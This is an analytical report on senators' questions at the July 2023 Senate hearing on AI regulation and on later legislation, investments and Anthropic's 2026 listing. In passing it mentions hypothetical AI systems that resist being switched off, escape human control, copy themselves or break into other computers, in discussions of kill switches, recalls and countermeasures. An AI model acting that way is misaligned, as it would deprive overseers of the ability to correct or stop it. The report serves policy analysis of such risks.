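# Senators' questioning at the July 2023 Senate hearing on AI regulation: Blumenthal, Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn

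## The hearing and Richard Blumenthal's case for a new regulator

On 25 July 2023, a United States Senate subcommittee spent two and a quarter hours asking three experts how Congress should regulate artificial intelligence. The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law is part of the Senate Judiciary Committee and handles legal questions about technology, including online privacy. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member, the most senior member from the minority party.

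The July hearing was Blumenthal and Hawley's second on AI. At the first, in May 2023, they heard from Christina Montgomery of IBM, Gary Marcus of New York University and Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Blumenthal's office. Blumenthal opened that hearing by playing a fake recording of his own voice, cloned from his floor speeches, reading an introduction written by ChatGPT. Four days before the July hearing, seven companies made eight voluntary safety promises at the White House, known as the White House commitments. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

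The July witnesses all wanted binding rules. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommended safety tests that every new model must pass before release, a more secure supply chain for AI chips, and public money for research on testing. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and founder of the Mila institute in Quebec, asked for licences, independent audits and a large research effort, including work on defending against AI systems that escape human control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, backed a national agency and also proposed recalls, which would force AI systems that had broken a rule off the market.

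The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the official transcript, records a hearing that ran from 3:07 to 5:22 p.m. Five of the subcommittee's eleven members attended, including Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who is listed as present but has no recorded questions. Blumenthal set seven-minute rounds and said he expected more than one. He took four turns and Hawley three, while Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had one each. Blumenthal saved his questions about what to put in a bill for his later turns, when only he and Hawley were still asking questions.

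### "Real laws"

Blumenthal's argument started from social media, where he said Congress's mistake "was to delay and disregard the dangers." He thought AI was moving faster and that nobody would stop it, and he didn't expect the pause in development that some experts had called for. He saw a gold rush with no rules and hardly any law enforcers, in which companies under economic pressure can cut corners. The hearing's purpose was therefore to move from general principles to "real laws, enforceable laws."

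This is why Blumenthal only partly welcomed the White House commitments. He called them "profoundly significant" and, in the next sentence, "unspecific and unenforceable." President Biden had described the same promises as "real" and "concrete" in his *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), mostly supports Blumenthal. He was right about enforcement, since the document names no penalty or auditor, a gap that Claims Journal (2023) pointed out the day before the hearing.

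The commitments vary more in how specific they are. In one fairly exact promise, companies said they would restrict access to the weights of unreleased models (the trained parameters that make a model work) to staff whose jobs require it. The loosest promise is on red teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it behave badly. Companies promised to "give significant attention to" five kinds of risk, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. Blumenthal told the hearing that "a number of" the commitments merely promised attention. The phrase appears only once, but it covers the dangers that worried him most.

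Blumenthal did not make the stronger point that the promises mentioning particular models covered no model the public could use on the day of the hearing. A scope clause near the top of the document limits those promises to models more powerful than any then released, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The White House called the whole package "only a first step" towards binding obligations.

Blumenthal also took the commitments as proof that his own goals were achievable and would not stifle innovation. That doesn't follow, because a company's willingness to promise tests on its future models is weak evidence about the burden of needing a licence that the government could refuse.

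The standards he proposed, for which he claimed a growing bipartisan consensus, were these:

- a licensing regime, under which a company doing high-risk AI development would need government permission first;
- testing and auditing by objective third parties or, as he preferred, by a new public body;
- legal limits on certain uses of AI in elections and in nuclear warfare;
- transparency about what models can do and where they fail, including watermarks (signals embedded in AI output so that software can detect it), labels (notices that people can see) and disclosure when AI is in use;
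- access to data for researchers.

Blumenthal had concluded that a new regulator should enforce all this. He didn't mind whether Congress called it an agency, an administration or an office, so long as it had real enforcement power and money. (Senate negotiators, including Klobuchar, were still drafting a federal power to block unsafe models in September 2026, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).) More unusually, he also wanted the regulator to fund research on countermeasures, the AI equivalent of air bags and seat belts, so that it would not be "just a reactive body" that wrote rules and waited for trouble. The countermeasures would guard against such things as a system that resists being switched off or one that responds to a nuclear attack that never happened.

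He asked the panel whether such countermeasures were humanly possible and whether a body like this should develop them. The answers were friendly but awkward for him. Amodei thought measurement had to come first, because a regulator that cannot measure a danger becomes "a rubber stamp." Bengio thought good regulation might cut the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of 100, though he did not explain the calculation, and he wanted countermeasures for the remaining risk.

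Russell agreed that the body should fund and coordinate research, but said no government agency could match the industry's resources. He estimated that companies pursuing human-level AI were receiving roughly $10 billion a month in private money, about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation. That figure looks high. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, told the Senate that December that American AI startups had attracted over $38 billion that year, more than twice the total for the rest of the world, according to the Congressional Record (2023). Those numbers imply a worldwide total of about $5 billion a month. Even that would far exceed any plausible research budget for a regulator. Russell's remedy was to make the companies spend their own money. If a recalled system had to stay off the market until its maker could show the fault would never recur, the maker would have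 every reason to understand how its systems work.

### Nodding heads

When Blumenthal asked about the contents of a bill, he usually stated a proposition, gave his reasons, and asked whether the witnesses agreed. If he saw them nod, he said so "for the record." This was proper, since a transcript cannot otherwise show a nod, but some of the agreement recorded this way is much weaker than the rest. Blumenthal could also overstate how far the witnesses agreed. When he declared that all three thought superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away, Bengio replied that it could also take a couple of decades.

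The weakest case is the private right of action, a legal right for individuals to sue a company themselves without waiting for a regulator. Blumenthal argued for it well. He said that agencies often "become captive of the industries they're supposed to regulate," and that AI was too important for that. This worry also counts against his own proposal, because companies would have good reason to try to capture a licensing body with real power. Private lawsuits are a partial answer, because they can go ahead even if the regulator is unwilling to act.

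There is little evidence that the witnesses supported Blumenthal's general idea about litigation. He acknowledged that they weren't lawyers, said he hoped they would endorse the idea, reported nodding heads and went straight on to elections. No witness spoke. The official reporter noted nods on a later question but none here, so the only evidence of agreement is Blumenthal's own remark. The next day's summary from his office, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, omits the exchange. At most, three technologists did not object to the idea, and they had no chance to say who should be able to sue, for what harm, or under what standard of fault.

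Mandatory incident reporting had much clearer support from the witnesses. Blumenthal's model was the Federal Aviation Administration, which collects reports of accidents and failures. He said these reports warn consumers, deter companies from selling unsafe products and help the authorities oversee safety. An AI company that discovered an "Oh, my God, how did that happen?" incident had no duty to report it and no office to report it to. Blumenthal asked whether all three witnesses would favor a requirement. According to a note in the transcript, they nodded, and each then spoke. "Absolutely," Bengio said. Russell pointed out that recalls depend on reporting, since someone has to report a fault before anyone can order a system off the market.

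Blumenthal then asked whether such a duty would inhibit innovation, adding, "I would think not." Amodei agreed, saying that many areas had important tradeoffs but he didn't think this was one. His agreement carries some weight because he was the only witness whose company would have to file the reports. He also said Anthropic was piloting a process for telling other AI companies about biological risks, which he described as "less about reporting to the public." A confidential warning among competitors would do little for the consumers in Blumenthal's aviation example, but the senator did not pursue the distinction. No one said what would count as an incident or how quickly a company must report one.

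Blumenthal asked whether the law should require "safety brakes" as part of testing and auditing, and only Amodei answered. The term was Microsoft's, for a requirement that someone be able to shut an AI system down, and Blumenthal linked it to Russell's proposal for a kill switch. Amodei said the idea made a lot of sense, but he went on to describe something different. He said tests would ideally catch a danger before release, but because the science of measurement was still poor, a system that had passed would at some point turn out to be unsafe, so there had to be a way of "recalling things" or modifying them. Russell had distinguished the two ideas in his opening statement: a kill switch stops a running system that is breaking into other computers or replicating itself, while a recall takes a product off the market. A law could require one without the other. Amodei clearly supported recall,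 but his answer gave little indication of his view on safety brakes.

Blumenthal then asked how AutoGPT fitted in. Amodei said the name referred to using chatbots that weren't designed to act on their own to take actions on the internet. He said they weren't very good at it yet and he saw no great danger in them, but they might be "a taste of the future." Neither man said how a brake would work on such a system, which anyone could assemble from a chatbot already on sale.

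The last of these questions was whether legislation should set qualifications for the people who test AI models. Anthropic had spent months with biosecurity experts looking for ways its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Another company, which Blumenthal did not name, had used graduate students for the same job. Amodei said he was "spiritually" aligned with the idea and agreed that the level of expertise had to be very high, but he declined to criticize any company. He cared less about fixed requirements than about a process with "some living element to it," so that the rules would change when a test proved unreliable. He compared the situation to the first years of flying, when people looking at an aircraft had little idea what would make it crash.

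That is the most useful answer Blumenthal got on the subject, but it complicates his plan, because qualifications written into a statute are the kind of static rule Amodei thought least important. Amodei also had a stake in the question, since a rule requiring expert testers would have required Anthropic's rivals to do what Anthropic was already doing.

A draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico obtained in October 2026, gives some idea of how far Amodei's assent went. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would have independent evaluators register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The labs could pay those evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. The draft therefore kept outside testing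 and a duty to report in some form, but it gave the government less power to block models than Amodei had supported in 2023, when he told the subcommittee that models should have to pass their tests before release "at all." Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft arguably made a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was. Anthropic soon promised changes, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

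### The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act

Blumenthal closed the hearing by celebrating "bipartisan unanimity that we need guidance from the Federal Government," though only four senators had spoken. He and Hawley already had a bill before the Senate, and within five months a Republican who had not attended the hearing opposed it.

Section 230 is the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. It was never obvious that this protection covered chatbots, which compose their own replies, and Axios' *First look* (2023) reports that legal experts already doubted it when the bill appeared. Hawley later told the Senate that he had asked company witnesses about this at a Judiciary hearing that year, and that all of them said Section 230 did not protect them.

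Under the bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023), Section 230 would not limit any civil claim or criminal charge against an online service if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence." The bill defines generative AI as a system able to generate new text, video, images, audio and other media from a person's prompts or other data. Platforms would keep their protection for removing objectionable material in good faith.

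The bill removes a defense but creates no new right to sue. Senator Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*, advertised it as empowering people harmed by generative AI to take companies to court, and Hawley described it similarly in his opening statement. Yet someone harmed by a chatbot would still need a claim under some other federal or state law. The private right of action that Blumenthal raised with the witnesses would have supplied that claim.

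A coalition of opponents told Senate leaders on 11 December 2023 that the bill was too sweeping and threatened free expression, content moderation and innovation (R Street, *S. 1993 Coalition Letter*, 2023). They have a point about its breadth, because the word "involves" could cover many services that use generative AI only incidentally. Their concern about moderation is weaker, given the protection that the bill leaves in place.

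Two days after the letter, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected. He complained that the bill, which had been before the committee since June, had never had a debate, a markup or any testimony. Blumenthal had mentioned it in his opening statement at the July hearing, but no senator had asked the witnesses about Section 230.

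Hawley reminded Cruz that he had once favored letting people take technology companies to court instead of trying to micromanage them. Cruz said he was still open to that if the liability was "focused and targeted" on conduct such as harming children. He feared that exposing every AI company to trial lawyers would make America lose its lead over China. Hawley replied that AI companies should face the same courts as any other business. They disagreed over whether AI should fall under ordinary liability by default or only where Congress has singled out a harm, and neither persuaded the other.

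Blumenthal remained the bill's only cosponsor, and GovInfo's official status file shows no committee action after the referral. The bill died with the 118th Congress on 3 January 2025, according to BillTrack50's *US S1993*. The campaign against Section 230 has since broadened. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February on a bipartisan Senate bill to end the law, and the Commerce Committee took testimony on changing it in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court* (2026). Hawley also introduced the AI LEAD Act with the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin. Unlike S. 1993, it would classify AI systems as products, so that people harmed by one could bring a product liability claim, according to Senator Hawley's office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

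## Josh Hawley's questions about who owns AI and who profits

Hawley was as eager as Blumenthal for Congress to act, but he hardly mentioned a new regulator. In his opening statement, he set out four priorities for legislation: "workers; kids; consumers; and national security." He had no doubt that Google, Microsoft and Meta would do well out of AI, but he was less confident that the American people would. He said the companies' profitability did not interest him at all.

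Hawley's remedy was to give people access to the courts. He said of their rights, "If they can't get into court to enforce them, they don't mean anything." He was proud of the Section 230 bill for this reason, though it would only have removed a defense. He also feared that AI would end up in the hands of one, two or three corporations that were "basically governments unto themselves," alongside the US government and foreign entities. He called this "the true nightmare" and thought it likely because the companies moving into AI were "all the same people" that had escaped regulation over social media.

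Lawsuits don't address the fear of concentrated ownership very well. They can compensate people for particular harms, but they leave the ownership of the technology unchanged, and the largest companies can best afford to lose them. The usual legal tool against concentrated ownership is antitrust law, which Hawley did not raise at the hearing. He had connected antitrust to AI by February 2025, when he questioned Gail Slater, the nominee to run the Justice Department's antitrust division. He told her that he was extremely worried about monopoly power in AI and that antitrust enforcement was "a critical part" of giving power back to individuals, according to his office's *Hawley Questions Trump DOJ Antitrust Nominee on Antitrust Enforcement* (2025).

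*Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published by Senator Hawley's office the day after the July hearing, summed up his questions under three subjects: Big Tech's role in smaller AI firms, the supply chain (mostly Taiwan and chips), and the offshoring of AI jobs. Almost as an afterthought, he also asked about personal data, an idea that later became a bill.

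### Google's stake in Anthropic

Hawley spent all of his first turn questioning Amodei. He first asked whether Google owned a significant stake in Anthropic. Amodei said yes and volunteered that Google controlled no board seats. He didn't know the exact size of the stake, but suspected it was in the "low double digits" and said he "would need to follow up on this." Hawley then cited press reports of $300 million for at least 10 percent of the company, and Amodei said that sounded broadly correct.

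The Financial Times had reported that Google made the investment in late 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley presses Anthropic CEO over Google stake and influence*. At that price, Anthropic was worth at most $3 billion. Amodei's guess was about right, but it is odd for a chief executive to be vague about such a large shareholder. He had not mentioned Google's investment in his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023).

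Amodei's promised follow-up does not appear in the Senate Judiciary Committee's contents list for the printed record. Blumenthal held the record open for two weeks, but the list has only the three witnesses' prepared statements, the witness list and a newspaper article that Hawley submitted. Amodei may have answered privately.

Hawley turned next to OpenAI, where Amodei used to work. He cited press reports that Microsoft's stake approached 49 percent and called this "not controlling, but it's awfully, awfully close." He also mentioned a report that Amodei had left partly because of Microsoft's money. He invited Amodei to comment but asked another question before Amodei could respond, so the transcript has no answer on either point. In calling the stake close to controlling, Hawley assumed that a share of a company brings a matching share of the votes, but he never asked whether Microsoft's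 did.

Hawley then asked why nobody had publicized Google's investment when it happened. Amodei said he couldn't speak to Google's decisions. That was a weak answer, since Anthropic was a party to the deal and could have announced it. He volunteered that training a model requires chips and that Google's investment "came with a commitment to spend on the cloud." Some of Google's money would therefore return to Google as payment for computing.

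Amodei disagreed, saying that Anthropic's relationship with Google was "primarily focused on hardware" rather than on commerce or governance. But a contract to buy computing from an investor is a commercial relationship in the ordinary sense. Hawley asked about Google Search instead of asking how much Anthropic had agreed to spend, for how long, and what would happen if it wanted to buy elsewhere.

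Hawley asked whether there were plans to build Claude into it. "That's not occurring at the present time," Amodei said. Hawley replied that he knew that and was asking about plans. Amodei said he couldn't speak to future possibilities. The Information published its account the next day under the headline "Capitol Hill Stumps Anthropic on its Google Relationship."

### "In the eye of the beholder"

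Hawley asked about Search because Russell had just described how a language model could read everything a person had written and compose disinformation for that person alone. Hawley imagined such a model with the voter files of millions of people and information about which arguments persuaded each of them. He said that Google makes its money by getting and keeping people's attention, so a chatbot inside Search would give it extraordinary power.

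Amodei answered by describing constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model against a written list of principles. The model judges whether its own outputs are in line with the principles, and over many rounds it comes to follow them more closely. Anthropic's *Notice On Model Training* (2024) includes the principle "Please choose the response that is most respectful of everyone's privacy." Amodei said that under the principles Claude was not to produce misinformation or political bias, and he stressed more than once that the method was imperfect.

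Hawley asked whether Anthropic also told the model "not to help massive companies make a profit." Amodei repeated that he couldn't speak for Google, and explained the training loop. Hawley replied that he appreciated the effort, but that what counts as ethical is "in the eye of the beholder" and depends on who controls the technology. He said Google or Microsoft might think it perfectly ethical to capture as much of people's attention as possible, by any means, for as long as possible, and would call that business rather than misinformation.

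Amodei's reply did not answer this argument, because he had explained how a company gets a model to follow its principles, while Hawley was asking who chooses them. If the wrong people choose the principles, better training makes the problem worse, because the model follows them more faithfully. In his written testimony, Amodei said the principles address bias, factual accuracy, privacy, copyright and child safety, but a search engine could satisfy all of those and still be very good at keeping people scrolling.

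He could have given a better answer by repeating what he had mentioned earlier to Blumenthal, that Claude's constitution was public. Publishing the principles lets outsiders see what a company has chosen and complain when it changes them, though it gives outsiders no say in the choice. He could also have returned to his point about board seats, since a shareholder with no power over the board has a harder time rewriting a company's principles.

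Hawley's argument gives people good reason to distrust a company's definition of ethical behavior, but it doesn't supply a better one. Someone who sued because a chatbot was too good at holding their attention would need a legal standard for what counts as too good, and Hawley did not suggest one.

His example has also dated. Google was already developing its own chatbot, Bard, as the Washington Examiner noted at the time, so it did not need Anthropic to put one into Search. Google's Gemini models now compete with Claude for business customers.

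### Votes and contracts

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made public much of what Amodei could not recall. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. The 2026 figures in the table below come from the company's final prospectus and *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The 2023 figures come from the hearing, except for the one in the last row, which is also from the prospectus.

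| | 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's share of Anthropic | at least 10% | 13.4% |
| Google's total investment | $300 million | about $33 billion |
| Google's formal power | no board seats | non-voting shares |
| Anthropic's committed spending with Google | a commitment, size not given | at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Anthropic's revenue through cloud marketplaces | 11% | about 44% (first nine months) |

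Google's stake has barely changed in three years. Fortune (2026) reported in June that court documents confirmed the stake was roughly 14 percent and contractually limited to 15 percent. Amazon, which did not come up at the hearing, now owns slightly more, at 14.6 percent. It also has notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 percent if it could convert them all, but a cap in its contract currently prevents that.

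According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic partners mostly hold Class N stock, which gives them a claim on the company's value but no vote on how it is run. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, generally elects and removes a majority of the board, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Google has no vote, so Amodei's suggestion in 2023 that it did not govern Anthropic has held up.

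Amodei's claim that Anthropic's relationship with Google was not primarily commercial has not held up. Anthropic must pay Google $121.3 billion "regardless of actual usage," nearly four times what Google has invested. It has promised Amazon at least another $110 billion by April 2036. Many customers also buy Claude through their Amazon, Google or Microsoft cloud accounts, and the cloud company keeps a fee. These sales let the three companies see Anthropic's prices while they sell rival products.

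Google can also influence Anthropic through the terms of its funding. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more, of which $30 billion depended on milestones. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reported that Google can tie that $30 billion to revenue targets, which Anthropic blacked out in the public version of the contract. This comes close to what Hawley was asking about profit, because an investor with no votes can still give a company a strong reason to raise its revenue quickly.

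Anthropic acknowledges the problem in its prospectus, which states that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." It describes the resulting conflicts of interest as "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate," and warns that the cloud companies might put their own need for computing first. Companies list anything that could go wrong in this part of a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is evidence that Google has leverage over Anthropic, but not that Google has used it. Lina Khan, who opened a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into such deals when she chaired the agency, said that week that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

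This leverage has limits. Anthropic buys computing from several suppliers, so no single one can cut it off completely. Google's stake was worth about $147 billion at the listing price, and hurting Anthropic would damage that investment. But if Google and Amazon both kept more chips for themselves, the founders could not use their 50.1 percent of the votes to get replacements.

Hawley was right that the big technology companies would profit. By Lichtenberg's estimate, Amazon and Google have made a paper gain of roughly $260 billion on their Anthropic shares, on top of the rent and fees. Microsoft, the OpenAI backer Hawley asked about, also committed $5 billion to Anthropic in late 2025. But he was wrong that it would be "all the same people," because Anthropic, valued at about $1.5 trillion in its listing, is now a giant itself. Keeping Google out of the boardroom has left control with seven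 founders and a small group of trustees, which might not reassure a senator who fears that too few people control AI.

### Kenyan workers and American jobs

After asking about Taiwan in his second turn, Hawley raised a Wall Street Journal article, "Cleaning Up ChatGPT Takes Heavy Toll on Human Workers," and had it entered into the record. Contractors in Kenya had read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could teach ChatGPT to screen out such material, and they said the work had traumatized them. Hawley said a thousand or more workers were involved and twice read out their average pay, between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour. OpenAI had said it believed they were getting more than $12 an hour.

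Hawley called this "very old-fashioned, disgusting, immoral labor exploitation" and asked how widespread it was in the industry. Amodei said he could not speak for other companies, and neither professor answered.

Amodei could describe Anthropic's own practice. He said Constitutional AI, which uses one copy of a model to help train another, substantially reduced the need for this kind of human labor but didn't eliminate it. He believed that over 75 percent of the workers at Anthropic's contractors were in the United States and Canada, and that all of them earned more than California's minimum wage. He offered to give Hawley exact numbers.

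This answer was more responsive than any Amodei had given about Google, and Hawley welcomed it. But Amodei was speaking from memory about his own contractors, and he addressed only their pay and location. A higher wage does not make it less harmful to read accounts of sexual abuse all day, and nobody asked what Anthropic's contractors had to read or what support they received. Human reviewers also remained part of the process, evaluating Claude's responses for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy, according to Anthropic's 2024 training notice.

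Hawley then moved from the mistreatment of Kenyans to the loss of work for Americans, asking why the technology shouldn't be one that employs people in the United States "and pays them well." Fixing one of these problems may not help with the other. Moving the jobs to Missouri would take away even the low wages the Kenyan contractors earn. Constitutional AI, the part of Amodei's answer that does most to spare people from harmful work, gives that work to a machine, so it creates no jobs for Americans.

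Hawley said it was critical to find out about the companies' labor practices, but he did not propose a law. Blumenthal agreed with him about American jobs and added that the country would need to train people to do them.

### Property rights in personal data

In his last question, Hawley asked whether Congress should give every American a property right in their data, and whether AI companies should also have to pay people for using it. He said that much of the information that goes into the models, from credit histories to social media posts, was already on the web without people's real permission.

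Earlier in the afternoon, while explaining how Claude's constitution protected privacy, Amodei had said, "We don't train on, you know, publicly available information." If true, this would have put Anthropic largely outside this debate. Tech Policy Press's separate transcript has the same statement, with an extra stumble over "publicly," so the official reporter did not mishear him.

Amodei's statement was false as a description of Claude's training. Anthropic trained Claude 2, released that month, on data from websites, licensed data sets and users, according to DailyAI. The company's 2024 notice lists publicly available information from the internet as a training source. Given the context, Amodei may have meant that Anthropic did not seek out personal information. The notice does say that, but it also says that a large amount of data on the internet relates to people and that some of it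 may end up in the training data. No senator challenged the statement, and Hawley did not return to it when he asked his own question about data.

Only Bengio answered that question. He objected that it is often impossible to attribute an output to a particular piece of data, because the systems "are not just copying" but combining information from many sources. He said people who lose out, such as artists, would need another way to share in the proceeds. He thought the company should pay when an output was close enough to copyrighted material.

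This is a strong objection to a royalty, where a person gets paid each time a model draws on their data. It is weaker against Hawley's proposal of payment for using the data at all, because a company can keep records of what it trains on even if it cannot explain where a given sentence came from. Charging at that stage is difficult in practice because a training set may contain scraps about millions of people, many of them hard to identify, and each person's share could be tiny.

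Current practice differs greatly from Hawley's idea. In its notice, Anthropic relies on its "legitimate interests", not consent, as the legal basis for training on personal data. Depending on where they live, people can object or ask for deletion, but the company says it may refuse if it has a lawful reason.

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject in July 2025 with the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act. The bill would let people sue a company that used their personal data or copyrighted work to train AI without their express permission. This fits Hawley's belief that rights mean little unless people can sue to enforce them. It also avoids Bengio's objection, because the company would be liable for using the data, regardless of what the model later produces.

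A plaintiff would still have to show that a company had used their data, which is hard for an outsider to do. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, found that Anthropic's privacy documentation did not make clear which sources of data were relevant to Claude 4. The Senate referred the bill to the Judiciary Committee, and it will lapse in January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless it becomes law first.

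## Amy Klobuchar and Marsha Blackburn on elections, fraud, privacy and artists' pay

Blumenthal opened the questioning by asking the witnesses what immediate threats they saw to the 2024 elections, from misinformation to manipulated vote counts. He said that nothing focuses the attention of Congress like an election. All three witnesses talked about misinformation, but none mentioned vote counts, which Blumenthal raised again when he later summarized their comments. Klobuchar, who chaired the Rules Committee and was already working on election bills, was harder to satisfy.

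### Watermarks, labels and a red frame

Amodei wanted watermarks backed by a legal duty to label AI-generated material. The maker of an AI system would embed the watermark, while the duty to label would apply wherever the material appeared. He thought companies and researchers could do more about watermarks, and Congress could do more about labels. The two measures depend on each other, because a watermark doesn't help voters who never run the software to detect it, and a labeling law is hard to enforce if nobody can tell which clips are fake.

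Bengio agreed, but said that "people are not all going to obey that law." Anyone can download a model a company has released and cheaply tune it to act as a troll or make better deepfakes, without paying the hundred million dollars it costs to train one. He said he didn't know how to fix this. When Blumenthal asked for suggestions anyway, Bengio proposed that governments stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models, though this wouldn't affect those already released.

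He also wanted to restrict social media accounts to real people who had identified themselves, ideally in person. Companies would never do this alone because it would put off new users, he said, but they might welcome a rule that bound all of them. Such a rule would make it much harder to run thousands of fake accounts, but a real person could still post a fake video, and whistleblowers and dissidents would lose their anonymity. Blumenthal thanked him and called on Hawley, so nobody discussed the loss of anonymity.

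Russell worried most about foreign influence campaigns. He said a model could tailor disinformation to each recipient and do it "for a million people before lunch." He also said short pieces of machine-written text would be very hard to recognize, and described a proposal from the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, for AI companies to keep an encrypted store of everything their models produced. A platform could check an uploaded text against the store to learn whether a model had written it, without seeing anyone's private conversations. This avoids the difficulty of watermarking short texts, but it has the weakness Bengio had just described, because someone running a downloaded model at home would not add its output to the store. Changing a few words might also defeat a simple match.

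Russell also complained that dozens of coalitions were writing labeling standards, and he wanted governments to bring them together. He compared public information with the stock market and real estate, where auditors and title registries keep people reasonably honest. He said he did not want a "Ministry of Truth" and that courts have standards for finding the truth without saying what it is. But courts do decide what happened, and someone would have to license the fact-checkers in Russell's system.

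Later research gives some reason to doubt that tailoring messages to individuals is the main danger. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made much more difference than personalizing its messages, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The experiments measured opinions on political issues, not how people voted. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that half had no deceptive intent, and judged that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

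One of Klobuchar's bills would have required election material to say "Produced by AI," but she didn't think that was enough. Viewers could watch an entire fake video of Joe Biden or Donald Trump before a small label appeared at the end, and they might miss it. She asked Russell what more the law could do within the Constitution, which protects satire.

Russell began with credit cards, which used to come with 14 pages of tiny print until Congress required companies to state the interest rate and main fees prominently. Klobuchar interrupted to say that you can't compare a credit card to someone telling the country about a nuclear explosion that never happened. The stakes do differ, but Russell's point was only that the law can dictate how prominent a notice must be. He suggested "a big red frame around the outside of the image" for anything machine-generated.

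The frame addresses her objection about timing and would leave satire legal, but it relies on the person making the fake to add it. It also can't label audio, and the best-known fake of the 2024 campaign was a phone call. In January 2024 a political consultant, Steve Kramer, arranged calls to New Hampshire voters in which an imitation of Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the criminal charges in June 2025.

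Bengio urged great care with any use of AI in political advertising. Klobuchar objected that a fake might not be an advertisement, just something people circulate. He answered that many countries forbid all advertising for some period before an election, and that this would include spreading fake videos. A ban that broad would stop much ordinary political speech in the last days of a campaign, and American courts would probably strike it down.

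Klobuchar went beyond labels that September, when she and Hawley introduced the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would have banned materially deceptive AI-made audio and video of federal candidates, with exceptions for satire and news. Her committee approved it in May 2024, but it expired the following January. Its successors have not become law either. On 30 September 2026 Ted Cruz said the only major AI bill enacted in the current Congress was his own Take It Down Act, which bans publishing sexual images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Klobuchar was the lead Democrat on that law, which does not cover election fakes.

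### Cloned voices

Small banks had told Klobuchar they were afraid of AI scams in which a caller imitates a granddaughter's voice and asks for money. She asked what rules would stop people from using companies' AI for this. Amodei said scams and misinformation were closely related and again explained watermarks and labels, which don't help much here because scammers won't label their calls.

Klobuchar asked whether they were just going to let it happen. "It's already illegal to do that," Amodei said, adding that he would favor stronger protections and that the details were up to Congress. "Well, I hope so," she replied. He was right about the law, since fraud is illegal whoever's voice it uses. But she had asked what AI companies should have to do, and Amodei, who heads one, answered by citing the law that applies to people who commit fraud.

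She then asked about protection for the person whose voice had been copied. About half the states gave people control over the use of their name, image and voice, she said, and victims elsewhere had little recourse. She asked Bengio whether he would support a federal law. "Certainly, but I would go further," he said. Counterfeiting money carries very high criminal penalties, and he thought the penalties for counterfeiting humans should be at least as high. The comparison makes the deterrent clear, but comedians and filmmakers often have good reasons to imitate real people, and hardly anyone has a good reason to print dollar bills.

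Klobuchar and Blackburn have both championed the NO FAKES Act, which would create the right that Klobuchar described. The bill cleared the Judiciary Committee by voice vote on 18 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). It would make a person's voice and visual likeness their intellectual property. It would ban distributing unauthorized deepfakes or offering products designed mainly to create them, and would require platforms to take the deepfakes down. A platform that made no good-faith effort could owe up to $750,000 per work. Parody, news and documentaries would be exempt, and people who think a platform has removed their work by mistake could file a counter-notice.

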